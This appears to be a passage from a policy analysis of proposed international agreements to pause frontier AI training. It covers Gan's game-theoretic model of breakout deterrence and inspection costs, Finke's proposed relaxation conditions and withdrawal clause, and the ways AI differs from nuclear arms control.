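Gan examines how an agreement could weaken even if both countries obeyed it and nobody's AI improved. In the scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop advancing their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. They keep installing chips, so each country's compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

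At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If it waits a year before cheating, it starts at the same level of AI but with twice the research capacity, and catches up in 8.61 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.74 months. In the main example, this catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time a state has to respond to a rival's breakout before the breakout becomes decisive.

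A shorter window for discovering a breakout and responding to it makes cheating harder to deter. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time. If the other discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

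Inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. Their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

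| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

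The agreement lasts longer if cooperation is worth more or monitoring costs less. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and both can verify it, cooperation remains possible until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. Gan's game stops applying at that point because the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the date does not mark a failure of cooperation.

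Other changes shorten the agreement or prevent it. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. So does giving the follower as much compute as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement between near-equals would therefore need cheaper monitoring than one between a clear leader and a distant follower.

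This is an unusual commitment problem because the outside option of a state that cheats improves while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. In Gan's equations, freezing the number of chips as well would stop the window from shrinking, but it would also hold back every business that needed more computing power.

Gan's dates are not forecasts. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. Using the scenario's own, much higher risk of catastrophe from a race, Gan finds cooperation possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart it even after catching the follower cheating, so the threat to restart would not deter cheating.

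The standard of deterrence is also low. With a 32 percent chance of timely discovery, 68 percent of attempted breakouts would succeed, and the agreement relies on neither country wanting to try. A cautious government might want at most a 10 percent chance of a successful breakout. By Gan's formula, that would require 0.19 findings a month even at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for.

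Gan counts the money and effort that go into monitoring, but the biggest omission is the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory. If fear of exposing secrets kept monitoring below 0.045 findings a month, the shortest workable window would rise to 8.5 months, and cooperation would fail soon after month 12.

### When should the limits end?

Finke's proposal concerns how an agreement would end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have capped training compute and that some countries with weaker AI industries have not joined. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose "relaxation conditions", which are tests that must be passed before the cap can rise. These conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not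 agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with conditions for ending once its purpose was achieved. They mostly cover states that want to leave early. A fixed term is easy to verify, but companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the last years preparing for a race. A five-year term is also long by the other estimates here. If compute requirements halved every year, the cap would have lost most of its effect by then, and in Gan's main example cooperation fails in less than two years.

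A party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips for a training run at the cap and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once could resume training before the outsider caught up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which is an odd precedent because Japan ended that treaty by giving notice.

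Four months' notice of withdrawal may be short enough for a signatory worried about an outsider, but it gives the other signatories little warning. A country could build data centres for lawful commercial work, give notice, and begin a huge training run four months later. An escalator clause like the one in the London treaty of 1930 would be less drastic than withdrawal. If an outsider reached the cap, the cap would rise for every party and the rest of the agreement would continue.

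Countries outside an AI agreement may also be a smaller problem than China was for the INF Treaty. China could build missiles regardless of how many the superpowers had, but a country that makes most of its AI progress by copying the leaders would slow down once the leaders stopped producing new ideas. This depends on how much the country copies, and Gan's figure of 81 percent comes from fitting the model to a scenario, not from measurement.

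### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. A government that signed an AI agreement would have to enforce it on companies with a strong interest in ending it. Finke expects companies to put great effort into meeting the conditions for relaxing the agreement, whether or not the danger has passed. Private development may make monitoring easier, since a company with thousands of employees has many potential whistleblowers. But a government that meant to cheat could move the work to a small military programme.

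AI also makes money, unlike a warhead. Giving up missiles saved the superpowers the cost of maintaining them, but a cap on AI would cost the parties more each year if the products they went without became more valuable. A limit on new training is less costly than a ban on AI because companies can keep selling the models they have. It is also more practical, because nobody can be sure that a rival has deleted every copy of a trained model, whereas inspectors could watch the superpowers destroy their intermediate-range missiles.

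The most hopeful difference is that an AI system built in secret could escape control and harm everyone, and might destroy the country that cheated. A successful secret missile programme mainly endangers the other side.

In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. If the governments believed that all three chances were zero, the gain from cooperation would fall from 1.5 to 0.6, and cheating would become more tempting. The shortest workable window would rise from 6.89 months to about 54, far more than the 12 available, so no agreement would be possible. One sceptical government would be enough to prevent an agreement, because both have to find the terms worthwhile.
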